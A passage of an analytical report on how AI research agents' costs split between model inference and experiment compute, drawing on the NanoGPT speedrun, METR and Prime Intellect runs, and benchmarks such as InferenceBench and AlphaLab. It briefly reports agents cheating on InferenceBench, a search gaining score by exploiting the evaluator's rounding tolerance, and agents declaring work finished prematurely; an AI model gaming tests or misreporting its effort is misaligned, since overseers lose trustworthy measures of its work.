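Lange and colleagues found a record solution to the 26-circle problem with 150 programs, and they say earlier methods typically needed thousands. Their method needs fewer partly because it chooses parent programs more carefully and drops near-copies, and partly because it shifts work towards whichever language models have produced the largest improvements.

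In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, ShinkaEvolve made 2.4 model calls per program and OpenEvolve made 1.2. At the illustrative prices, each program cost about 16 cents with ShinkaEvolve and 7 cents with OpenEvolve, though their runs covered different mixes of tasks and models. If evaluation were free, ShinkaEvolve would have to succeed with less than half as many programs as OpenEvolve to be cheaper. If each evaluation cost $2, it would need only about 4% fewer programs than OpenEvolve.

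ShinkaEvolve's advantage in sample efficiency also appears to depend on the language model. Its original 150-program result used a mixture of commercial models. When Assumpção and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve with Qwen3-Coder and the same evaluation budget, OpenEvolve had the better average on eight of nine problems. They were promoting a rival system and made only three runs per problem, but Chen and colleagues also found OpenEvolve slightly ahead on circle packing when each system had $2 to spend on GPT-5.6 Terra.

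FrugalEvo, built by Chen and colleagues, lowers the cost of each proposal by splitting the work between two models. An expensive model suggests several strategies in one call. A cheap model writes a first version of each, and the system ranks the strategies by their scores. The cheap model then refines the most promising strategy, using feedback from failed attempts, until it stops improving. Every prompt begins with the text that changes least, so the provider can charge the cached rate for as much of it as possible.

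FrugalEvo's best circle-packing run with GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna reached its top score after $1.68 of model calls. With the two GLM models, FrugalEvo reached a score almost as high for $0.55. Chen and colleagues put the average cost of similar scores at about $50 for two earlier multi-agent systems.

FrugalEvo's savings are large, but its record score means little. Its best solution scored 2.635996, about five parts in a million above ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983, and it gained some of that score by enlarging the circles slightly within the evaluator's tolerance for rounding errors.

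Tests on a signal-filtering task give better evidence for dividing the work between the two models. With the same $2 budget, Terra alone averaged 0.685, Luna alone 0.749 and the two together 0.778. Luna did better than Terra because it is cheaper, so the budget paid for many more attempts.

Those extra attempts need testing, and a budget that counts only model calls leaves out that cost. At the token use in the break-even example, $2 buys about 20 programs from Terra or 200 from Luna. If each test takes one minute on a CPU core, 200 tests cost about 17 cents. If each takes ten minutes on a GPU that costs $2 an hour, testing costs about $7 for Terra's programs and $67 for Luna's. FrugalEvo's approach therefore suits problems where testing is cheap, like those Chen and colleagues chose.

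In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent runs each island and can write and run its own small experiments before submitting a program for scoring. On bin packing and job scheduling, AgenticEvolve reached the final quality of both OpenEvolve and an otherwise identical system that could not run these experiments. It did so with far fewer formal evaluations, at a broadly comparable inference cost. Whether it was cheaper depended on the model and the budget.

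The number of formal evaluations understates AgenticEvolve's experiment compute because an agent may run up to ten experiments of its own before each submission. A run with 90 submissions could therefore include 900 such experiments. On these tasks, the experiments are small scripts that cost little. If testing an idea meant training a neural network, they could cost more than the evaluations they replaced.

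Pelleriti and colleagues found that language models spend much of a search adjusting numbers in existing programs, which conventional software can do instead. They took programs from midway through mathematical runs and asked a language model once to identify the adjustable numbers. They then used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing which settings to try next, to test 24 combinations. Of the 15 programs they compared with the end of the run, 13 matched or beat the full search's best score after this tuning.

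Replacing the last 25 iterations of a 100-iteration run with Bayesian optimisation saves money almost entirely on inference. Those iterations cost about $1.76 in model calls at the illustrative prices, plus 25 evaluations, while Bayesian optimisation needs one model call and 24 evaluations. This removes most of the cost of those iterations when evaluations are cheap, but hardly changes the bill when each evaluation trains a model for an hour.

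## Costs of agents that run experiments for days or weeks

In evolutionary code search, the designers fix the loop in advance, and each new program gets one evaluation. A research agent with its own GPU server chooses what to run, how often to repeat it and when to stop. Over days or weeks, those choices largely determine whether inference or experiment compute costs more. The most detailed cost figures come from agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest.

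### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100s. Validation loss measures the model's error on text it hasn't seen. They may change the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights) and the code, and each record becomes the starting point for the next.

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed the contest's first 77 records. 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over almost two years. The contest also produced Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models have since adopted. Four of the records are credited to an AI system alongside a person, but nobody has disclosed how much compute those systems used.

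A single experiment is cheap. Record 78, from March 2026, took 85.56 seconds:

$$\frac{8 \times 85.56 \text{ s}}{3{,}600 \text{ s}} \approx 0.19 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

That is about 48 cents at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an H100. Training times and losses vary from run to run, so confirming a small gain takes many repeats. Eight repeats cost about $3.80, plus the cost of the time spent starting and compiling the program, which the contest's timing excludes.

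### METR's $10,000 runs

In July 2026 METR published results from six long runs, each with a different model. Every agent began from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 on API calls and GPU time combined over five days. Each had continuous access to four servers with a total of 32 H100s and could run experiments in parallel. METR told the agents to explore with a few training runs and confirm promising changes with eight runs.

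Experiments accounted for roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and inference accounted for the rest. An agent that spent the full $10,000 would have spent $7,000–9,000 on GPUs and $1,000–3,000 on tokens. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPU spending would cover 2,800–3,600 hours, or 73–94% of the time available on 32 H100s over five days.

METR thinks its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, was inefficient. The GPUs were always available, so the agents ran many experiments, probably more than they needed. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program. Running each variant eight times would take about 990 GPU-hours of timed training, or $2,500. If GPT-5.5's GPU bill was typical, most of it paid for further repeats, compilation, warm-up or waiting.

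If a more efficient harness halved the GPU time without changing the number of tokens, inference's share of the cost would rise from 10–30% to 18–46%. But METR doubts that a more efficient harness would lead the agents to much larger improvements.

Those improvements were modest. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured their programs again. These checks were expensive. METR tested at least the three best programs from every $500 of spending and ran each one at least 40 times. For a $10,000 run, that means at least 60 programs and 2,400 training runs, or about $1,140 of GPU time. METR did this afterwards, so this cost is probably in addition to the $10,000.

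### What people spent on the same task

METR also estimated the cost of human progress, to find the budget at which people become better value than agents. It interviewed two contributors who held 25 records between them. They had spent an average of 24 hours on each of the six records METR asked about, and METR values their time at $150 an hour. Each had also spent $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or $240–320 per record.

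| | Researcher | Experiments | Experiments as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor, one record | $3,600 of labour | $240–320 | 6–8% |
| METR agent, one $10,000 run | $1,000–3,000 of tokens | $7,000–9,000 | 70–90% |

The human contributors used 7–9 cents of GPU time for every dollar of their own time. The agents used $2.33–$9 of GPU time for every dollar of tokens, which is 26 to 135 times the human contributors' ratio.

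Most of this gap arises because the agents cost less per hour than a human researcher. Over five days, their tokens cost about $8–25 an hour, while a person at $150 an hour costs 6 to 18 times as much. If the agents had cost $150 an hour around the clock, the same experiments would have made up only 28–33% of the total cost.

The rest comes from heavier use of GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the human contributors used 4–5 GPU-hours per hour of work, while the agents used 23–30. The two people paid at least part of the cost themselves, so they had good reason to be careful. One started on a free A100 from Google, tracked spending closely and mostly ran one experiment at a time. Both said contributors commonly work on a single GPU and rent a full server only for the final tests.

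The human contributors also spent much of their time on work that needs little computing. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours examining the model's behaviour to find a hypothesis, then three to five hours tuning it on an H100. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one contributor told METR. The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, and each adjustment needed its own training runs. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the changes by the two best models worth merging, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

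The human figures are rough. They come from two unusually productive people recalling their hours long afterwards, and they leave out the free GPU time. They also leave out about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this time would add 28 hours to each and more than double the labour. These omissions and recall errors could move the human share of 6–8% by several points, but not close to the agents' 70–90%.

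METR estimates that people need $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. This excludes GPU costs, which is reasonable given how little people spent on GPUs. By that estimate, Opus 4.8 was at least as good value as a person up to about $3,300 of spending, and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. These limits depend heavily on the labour estimate. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, the limits fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5.

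### Prime Intellect's two-week campaign

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a larger campaign on another track of the contest, where the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 hours (the H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory) and 23.9 billion tokens, including cached ones.

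This comes to about 1.3 GPU-hours and 2.3 million tokens per training run. To convert the totals to dollars, we assume that fresh input costs $5 per million tokens, cached input $0.50 and output $25, and that output makes up 0.5% of all tokens. The table shows the inference share for different cached fractions and H200 prices.

| Input read from cache | Inference cost | Share at $2 per H200-hour | Share at $3 | Share at $4 |
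|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $121,900 | 81% | 74% | 69% |
| 80% | $36,300 | 56% | 46% | 39% |
| 90% | $25,600 | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| 95% | $20,200 | 42% | 33% | 27% |
| 98% | $17,000 | 38% | 29% | 23% |

Without the cache discount, inference would make up most of the total cost at any of these GPU prices. At the cached fractions of 94–98% found in other long agent runs, its share would be roughly a quarter to two-fifths. This likely range overlaps the top of METR's range, although METR's agents had a different target and different hardware.

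The two agents used the GPUs very differently. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, Codex made 8,224 of the 10,428 archived runs and Claude Code made 2,204, yet Claude Code achieved the better result, 2,930 steps against Codex's 2,950. Codex almost never paused, but it could spend hours on the same few settings, and it sometimes stopped training runs too early to learn much from them. Claude Code repeatedly decided that it had finished and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first session.

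Claude Code may have done better for reasons other than its choice of experiments. It spent more of its effort reading other contestants' public code, and it found one of its most useful methods there after a person restarted it. When Prime Intellect told both agents to try only new ideas, they made 335 runs without improving on the baseline.

People intervened about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly to check on progress. Some interventions mattered more. Early on, for instance, people had to tell the agents to keep improving after beating the first target.

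### Different models, different ratios

A second study, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), covers 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent had a server with eight H200s and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days.

Prime Intellect's public results, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, appear to list the total tokens for each model's best run. GPU-hours are the length of the run times eight, which assumes that all eight GPUs were reserved throughout. The table uses the same token prices for every model and assumes that 95% of input tokens came from the cache and that an H200 costs $3 an hour. The differences in the last column therefore come from how the agents worked, not from differences in the models' actual token prices.

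| Model | Steps to target | GPU-hours | Tokens | Tokens per GPU-hour | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 1,670 | 800 million | 480,000 | 11% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 557 | 183 million | 330,000 | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 576 | 318 million | 550,000 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 1,171 | 2.9 billion | 2.5 million | 38% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 384 | 998 million | 2.6 million | 40% |
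| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 518 | 46 million | 89,000 | 3% |

On the same task and hardware, Sonnet 5 used about 29 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as Grok 4.5 and got almost the same result. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol using half the GPU time and a sixteenth of the tokens.

Prime Intellect found that the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) and did eight runs only when the result looked promising. They also retested old ideas after the training recipe had changed.

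An agent can learn more from the same GPU time if it analyzes its results well. In 42 runs, the agent found that repeating a program with the same seed gives slightly different results, but that these differences are much smaller than those between seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two programs using the same seed and detect differences that would otherwise take more runs to see.

A few agents also tested ideas in small simulations before using the GPUs for training. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped one uncertain optimiser after a simulation on a CPU, which avoided an expensive run. Simulations can also mislead. Kimi K3 used one to find settings that made a step of the optimiser almost mathematically exact, but the real training run came out slightly worse than before.

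The costs in the table leave out some necessary spending on runs that were later discarded. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. Two discarded 24-hour runs, each on eight GPUs, add 384 GPU-hours, or $1,152 at $3 per GPU-hour. That would increase Fable 5's GPU bill by 23% and Opus 5's by 69%.

### When each experiment takes hours

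An agent that starts a long training job has little to do until the job ends. In the ten-week project described earlier, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent submitted about 150 jobs. A typical job took 2.5 hours, and the longest took about six days. At first the agent kept checking the queue, so the researchers told it to end its turn after submitting a job, and a small script woke it when the job finished.

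At $1–2.50 an hour for a mixture of GPUs, the project's 2,400 GPU-hours would cost $2,400–6,000. Nobody logged its tokens systematically, but 100 million tokens, more than the rough estimate, would cost about $85 at the prices and 95% cached fraction used above, or 1–3% of the total. Without any cache discount, they would cost about $500, or 8–17%. Experiments would therefore account for most of the cost even if the token estimate were several times too low.

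The same design choice appears in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), a system that makes no model calls during training and instead uses an ordinary program to check whether the job is still running. The paper puts the cost of model calls at 8 cents per 24-hour cycle, against more than $50 a day for an agent that asks the model to check progress every few minutes. If the job occupies one GPU at $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, inference accounts for 0.1% of the total cost with the ordinary program and at least 45% with frequent model checks, even though the training and its results could be identical.

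Published GPU totals for several other systems are large enough to suggest how costs split between language-model inference and experiment compute, even without token costs. The table divides each total by the number of experiments.

| System | GPU-hours | Experiments | GPU-hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May campaign | 14,000 | 10,428 runs | 1.3 |
| ASI-Arch | 20,000 | 1,773 architectures | 11 |
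| Ten-week architecture project | 2,400 | 150 jobs | 16 |
| DeepScientist | 20,000 | 1,100 tested ideas | 18 |
| Camyla | 5,462 | 62 attempts (two on each of 31 datasets) | 88 |

ASI-Arch searches for new designs for language models. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system trained 1,773 small models, each with about 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens of text. This took around 10,000 of the project's roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. The rest went to testing the best designs at larger sizes and any other work. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the whole project would cost about $50,000, or $28 per design.

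If ASI-Arch used as many tokens per experiment as Prime Intellect's agents did in May, those tokens would cost about $2 at the same prices, and inference would be about 6% of the total. ASI-Arch uses one model to write each design, others to check its novelty and code, and another to analyse the result. Together, these calls would have to cost $28 per design to equal the cost of the GPUs.

Much of that GPU time did not go on the arithmetic of training. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ShinkaEvolve, training a 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens takes

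$$6 \times (2 \times 10^7) \times 10^9 = 1.2 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 at peak speed would need two minutes per design, but the exploration stage averaged 5.6 GPU-hours. Small models don't use a large GPU's full capacity, new designs often run slowly at first, and the total may include failed runs and benchmark tests. An agent that wrote faster code could therefore greatly reduce the cost of experiments without running fewer of them.

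DeepScientist, which Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, built at Westlake University, tries to improve on published methods in machine learning. It generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and produced 21 that Weng and colleagues count as scientific innovations. A language model scored the ideas first, so almost four-fifths never used a GPU. The project took more than 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 950 for each innovation. (Sixteen GPUs, the number the paper gives, provide only about 11,500 hours in a month, so this total must cover more than the month-long run it describes.)

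At $2.50 an hour, the GPUs cost about $45 per tested idea. If tokens cost $10 per tested idea, inference would make up 18% of the combined cost. The actual share could be higher, because DeepScientist used two expensive models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and also wrote papers about its successes.

Failed attempts use a large part of such budgets. *Camyla* (2026) describes a system that designs models for outlining organs and tumours in medical images. The system stops working on a problem once it beats the existing method. Successful attempts used 65 GPU-hours on average, while failed attempts used 130. These averages imply that 22 of the 62 attempts failed and used just over half of the GPU time.

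The split between inference and experiment costs depends on the research subject as well as the system. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) applies one search method to five kinds of model. A complete search took tens of GPU-hours for predicting how long people will watch a video, hundreds for ranking search results or recommendations, and thousands for pretraining language models. Unless spending on tokens grew just as fast, inference was a much smaller share of the total cost for pretraining than for predicting watch time.

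Stronger language models may allow designers to use fewer, larger experiments. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) addresses the same kind of problem as ASI-Arch but limits research to 80 rounds instead of 1,773. It divides the rounds among 16 AI researchers, all running GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning effort, and tests designs at about 150 million parameters. More reasoning per round raises inference's share of the total cost, while testing larger models lowers it, so the net effect is unclear.

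### A total without a split

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a total cost for one of its automated research projects. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap in five more days.

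The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Anthropic says this covers tokens and model training, but neither account gives the split. The total works out to about $22.50 per agent-hour, and the split depends on how many GPUs each agent used. If each used one H100 the whole time at $2.50 an hour, the GPUs would have cost $2,000 and inference would have been 89% of the total. If each used eight, the GPUs would have cost $16,000 and inference would have been 11%.

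The experiments were fairly small. The stronger model had four billion parameters, and a training run took less than two hours. Some of the methods trained 16 copies of the model and combined their answers, which may explain why each agent had eight GPUs. Wen and colleagues also found that agents did better without a fixed workflow. When agents chose their own steps, they tested an idea with a quick, small experiment before starting full training. This would save GPU time, but how much is unknown.

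In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures (such as deception) in an early version of Opus 4.8, a far larger model than those in the first project. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the cost, but each experiment must have used much more compute than those in the first project, since it involved training and testing a commercial-scale model.

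Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project has agents improve a small language model's training code. METR credits it with speeding up training, and Prime Intellect lists it among related work, but neither gives its cost.

### How the setup shapes the split

All of these figures depend on decisions people made before the agents started. METR published one long run per model, which is too few to separate a model's typical behavior from chance. In Prime Intellect's August study, two runs of the same model with the same harness were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, while Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were only ten steps apart in the final ranking.

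Prime Intellect's May campaign ran on GPUs that the company wasn't otherwise using, so each experiment added little more than the cost of electricity. This made it reasonable to run experiments with only a small chance of success. Those experiments might not be worth running at $3 per GPU-hour, so a customer who had to rent the GPUs would probably run fewer of them. Applying a rental price afterwards puts a value on the hardware, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done on a tighter budget.

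The harnesses also kept agents working after they would otherwise have stopped. METR's software prompted them to continue until they had used a large number of tokens, because agents often said they were finished without trying very hard. Prime Intellect's August instructions included "never stop, never ask for input", and the harness repeated the goal when a model got stuck. Some of the extra work was useful. Fable 5 was still finding improvements late in its run, but Opus 4.8, in METR's study, tried dozens of further settings after the last change it kept. The published split between inference and experiment compute includes this unproductive period, so it could differ from the split up to the last useful result.

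Experiments can cost more than inference even when each one takes only minutes. METR reports this directly, and Prime Intellect's May totals imply it too if an ordinary fraction of tokens was cached. The figures don't show that the agents needed so many experiments, however. In August, Prime Intellect told its agents to aim for the fewest training steps and didn't mention cost. Repeating some of those runs with a charge for every GPU-hour would show how much of the experiment spending was needed to get the results.

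## Comparisons that hold the hardware or the number of experiments fixed

Many benchmarks for research agents give every agent the same GPU for the same number of hours. Experiment compute then costs the same for every agent, so inference's share of the total cost depends only on what each agent spends on tokens. These benchmarks can also show whether agents that spend more on inference get better results from the same hardware.

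### InferenceBench: one GPU for two hours

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) tests how well agents can speed up a language model. In each run, an agent has one H100 and two hours to set up and tune a server for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The task has four versions, covering long prompts, long answers, many simultaneous users and a balance of all three. Each agent tries each version three times, so its twelve runs use 24 GPU-hours, which cost $47.76 at the benchmark's rate of $1.99 an hour.

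The table shows nine of the 15 agents, named by their models. The speedup is an average relative to a basic server, and any run that failed or in which the agent cheated counts as no speedup.

| Agent's model | API cost, 12 runs | GPU cost | Inference share | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $24 | $48 | 33% | 3.8 |
| GLM-5 | $30 | $48 | 38% | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $34 | $48 | 42% | 1.2 |
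| GPT-5.5 | $54 | $48 | 53% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $62 | $48 | 56% | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $136 | $48 | 74% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $203 | $48 | 81% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | $228 | $48 | 83% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $1,597 | $48 | 97% | 2.3 |

The other six agents had shares between 39% and 78%. Opus 4.7 is an outlier, costing nearly 12 times as much as Opus 4.6. The paper attributes this to higher API spending per token, but doesn't explain why the difference is so large.

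Across all 15 agents, those with higher API costs did not tend to achieve larger speedups (rank correlation −0.04). Sonnet 4.6 was expensive and came first, but GLM-5 came second at about a seventh of its API cost. With only three runs per version, many of the differences in speedup are within the margin of error. The comparison also mixes models of different ability and price, so it can't show what one model would gain from a larger token budget.

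Reliability mattered more than spending. Only five of Opus 4.7's 12 runs ended with a valid server. In a separate test with instructions to change one thing at a time, log each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks, 11 of 12 runs succeeded. The average speedup rose from 2.3 to 8.6, higher than any agent's average in the main comparison.

SMAC, a conventional search program that uses Bayesian optimisation, did better still, reaching a speedup of 11.5 with the same two hours of GPU time and no language-model calls. Even random search reached 10.2. People had prepared both searches by listing the settings to vary in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. But the agents could read about the same settings in vLLM's documentation, and 94% of their runs ended up using vLLM anyway.

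The agents mostly failed to use their GPU time for new experiments. In the median run, the agent tried one set of non-default vLLM settings and spent the rest of the time checking, repairing or restarting the server. Some agents found a good configuration and then lost it. Opus 4.6 would have scored 7.8 instead of 3.9 if it had been scored on the best server it had running at any point.

More time did not solve this, as Opus 4.5's speedup rose from 2.4 with one hour to 3.4 with two, but fell to 3.2 with eight. Twelve eight-hour runs cost $191 in GPU time, four times as much as the standard set.

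### Longer experiments lower the share

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also gave each agent one H100, but for ten hours. The agent must train a small language model to do well on one test, such as school mathematics or writing code. Pairing four models with seven tests gives 28 tasks, which take up to 280 GPU-hours, or about $700 at $2.50 an hour.

API costs ranged from under $35 to about $910 per "run". A run here must mean all 28 tasks, because an Opus 4.5 run cost about $420 while one of its tasks cost only $4.62. On that reading, inference was less than 5% of the total cost for GPT-5.2 and about half for Opus 4.6, whose API cost was $600–750 per run. Their scores were close, at 21.4% and 23.2%. The most expensive model, Qwen3 Max, scored 7.4%, slightly below the 7.5% that the small models scored with no training.

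The next table shows the API cost per GPU-hour for four of the models that appear in both benchmarks with the same agent software.

| Model | API cost per GPU-hour, InferenceBench | API cost per GPU-hour, PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.00 | under $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $7.02 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.15 | $1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.69 | $2.14–2.68 |

Each model's token cost per GPU-hour was at least twice as high in InferenceBench as in PostTrainBench, probably mainly because training jobs leave the agent waiting. In the $4.62 task, Opus 4.5 started a training job that ran for almost six hours before hitting a time limit with 38% of the work done. The agent took only 104 turns in more than nine hours. InferenceBench also restarted any agent that stopped early, which kept it using tokens. If some PostTrainBench agents stopped before the ten hours were up, their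 true cost per GPU-hour would be higher than the table shows.

Newer models score higher with the same GPU time. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scores 32.9% on PostTrainBench, again with one GPU and ten hours per task.

### AlphaLab: used and reserved GPU time

AlphaLab, a Morgan Stanley system, limits each campaign to 50 experiments, which a Strategist proposes and Workers carry out. Hogan and colleagues report API costs of $120–200 for campaigns with the three models that produced valid results, and they estimate that renting the GPUs would add $100–600.

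One of AlphaLab's tasks is to train the best possible language model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one H100. If all 50 experiments use their full time, the GPU time used is

$$50 \times \tfrac{20}{60} \approx 16.7 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The campaign reserved four H100s for about 40 hours, or 160 GPU-hours.

With GPT-5.2 as its model, the campaign cost about $150 in API calls. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the two ways of counting give very different results:

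| GPU time counted | GPU cost | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Used: 16.7 hours | $42 | 78% |
| Reserved: 160 hours | $400 | 27% |

The GPUs were therefore training models for only about a tenth of the time they were reserved. Running four experiments at once, they could have finished all 50 in just over four hours. Most of the other 36 hours went to exploring the data, building the scoring system, and writing and repairing code. The 16.7-hour figure is approximate because it leaves out short tests and final scoring but counts a full 20 minutes for experiments that crashed early.

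AlphaLab submits its jobs to a scheduler that many organisations use to share a cluster. If other people's jobs can run when AlphaLab leaves the GPUs idle, used time is the better measure of cost. But someone who rents a four-GPU server for the campaign pays for all 160 hours, including the idle time.

When experiments are longer, the GPU time they use is closer to the GPU time the campaign holds. AlphaLab's traffic-forecasting task allows two hours per experiment, so 50 experiments could use up to 100 GPU-hours, or $250. With $180 in API calls, inference would be 42% of the total cost at that maximum. If the campaign held all four GPUs for 40 hours, inference would be 31%.

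The $150 may also be too high. Hogan and colleagues repeated the experimental phase of the GPT-5.2 campaign and put the cost of each repeat at $50–70, although the repeats used about as many tokens as the original. Possibly only the lower figure includes discounts for cached tokens. If inference cost $60, it would be 59% of the total with experiment compute priced by time used, and 13% with it priced by time reserved.

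### What extra inference adds to 50 experiments

Hogan and colleagues also compared AlphaLab with a much simpler system modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch. This greedy loop proposes one change, trains the model and keeps the change only if the result improves. Both systems used GPT-5.2 and had 50 experiments, so the comparison tests whether a more elaborate use of the language model gets better results from the same number of experiments.

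The greedy loop reached a validation loss of 1.020 bits per byte at a cost of about $50, while AlphaLab reached 0.970 for about $150. If these figures are taken at face value, an extra $100 of inference lowered the loss by about 5%.

Chance could explain much of that difference. Five AlphaLab runs with the same inputs, including the original, scored 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020 (lower is better). The original run, at 0.970, was the second best, and the worst matched the greedy loop. AlphaLab's mean score was 0.994, 0.026 better than the greedy loop, and the standard deviation between its runs was 0.025. The greedy loop ran only once, and if the two systems were equally good, that run would still finish last of the six about one time in six.

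AlphaLab's extra cost over the greedy loop is also uncertain. If the repeat runs are priced correctly, the difference was small, and AlphaLab's advantage would have to come from how it used the tokens.

Two tests that removed parts of AlphaLab support that explanation. Without the first phase, in which an agent studies the data and reads earlier research, the loss rose to 1.091, almost four standard deviations above the average of the five full runs, although this phase uses only 1–2% of the tokens. Without the playbook, a shared record of what has worked and failed, the loss was 0.994, equal to the average of the full runs. Hogan and colleagues count this result as slightly worse because they compare it with 0.970.

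On traffic forecasting, AlphaLab cost about $180 and the greedy loop about $50, and AlphaLab's error was 21% lower. Even after 50 experiments, the greedy loop did slightly worse than a single model call that cost less than a dollar. Hogan and colleagues suggest that it got stuck improving a poor starting design. They ran each system only once on this task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of system. On the language-model task, AlphaLab reached 0.869 with Sonnet 4.6, for about $120, and 0.758 with Opus 4.6, for about $200. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.2 is more than eight times the standard deviation between repeat runs, though part of it may come from GPT-5.2's settings, since most of its campaigns used low reasoning effort. GPT-5.1-mini cost only about $40, but none of its 33 experiments produced a valid result because it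 never calculated the loss correctly, so their GPU time was wasted.

*AutoScientists* (2026) compares a team of agents with Autoresearch's single agent at equal experiment compute, but the team uses more tokens. Any advantage could therefore come from better teamwork or from more inference.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) holds inference fixed instead of the number of experiments, giving its system and AutoResearch one million tokens each per task. PrimeScientist used 38% of its tokens for planning, which left fewer for running experiments. It made 112 attempts across six tasks, compared with AutoResearch's 158, and its results were comparable or better. If each attempt needs the same GPU time, the extra planning cut experiment compute by 29%. That reduction would be trivial if each experiment took two minutes, but substantial if each took a day.

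### Earlier benchmarks

Agents in older benchmarks often left their hardware unused. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. Each agent had up to 24 hours per competition on an A10, a smaller data-centre GPU, or up to 1,800 GPU-hours for the full set. OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. At the model's prices at the time, $15 and $60 per million, those tokens would have cost about $2,800 without cache discounts. At an assumed $1 an hour, 1,800 GPU-hours would have cost $1,800, so inference would have been 61% of the combined cost.

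That $1,800 probably improved the results very little. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues ran GPT-4o with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, and it won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of competitions respectively, differences within the margin of error. In the logs they read from the two-GPU runs, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU.

In the same study, switching to a better model helped about as much as making six attempts instead of one. With one attempt, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions, and GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%. Making six attempts means reserving six times as much GPU time, although GPT-4o apparently didn't need the GPU. Achieving 17.0% in practice would also require someone to identify the best of the six attempts.

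Inference made up nearly all the cost of *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in API calls, while renting an A10 GPU for the same time would cost about $12 at $1 an hour. Inference would be 97% of the total. The share could be lower, because agents could also spend up to $1,000 on OpenAI services for their experiments, and the paper doesn't report how much they used.

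The experiments were small. Starace and colleagues reran each agent's finished code from scratch, which took 5.5 minutes on average. Raising o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its score from 24.4% to 26.0%. Starace and colleagues note that in RE-Bench, an earlier set of seven research-engineering tasks, agents also started faster than people and then fell behind.

Grading each PaperBench attempt with a language model cost another $66. Grading evaluates the agent and isn't part of the research, so this cost counts as neither researcher inference nor experiment compute.

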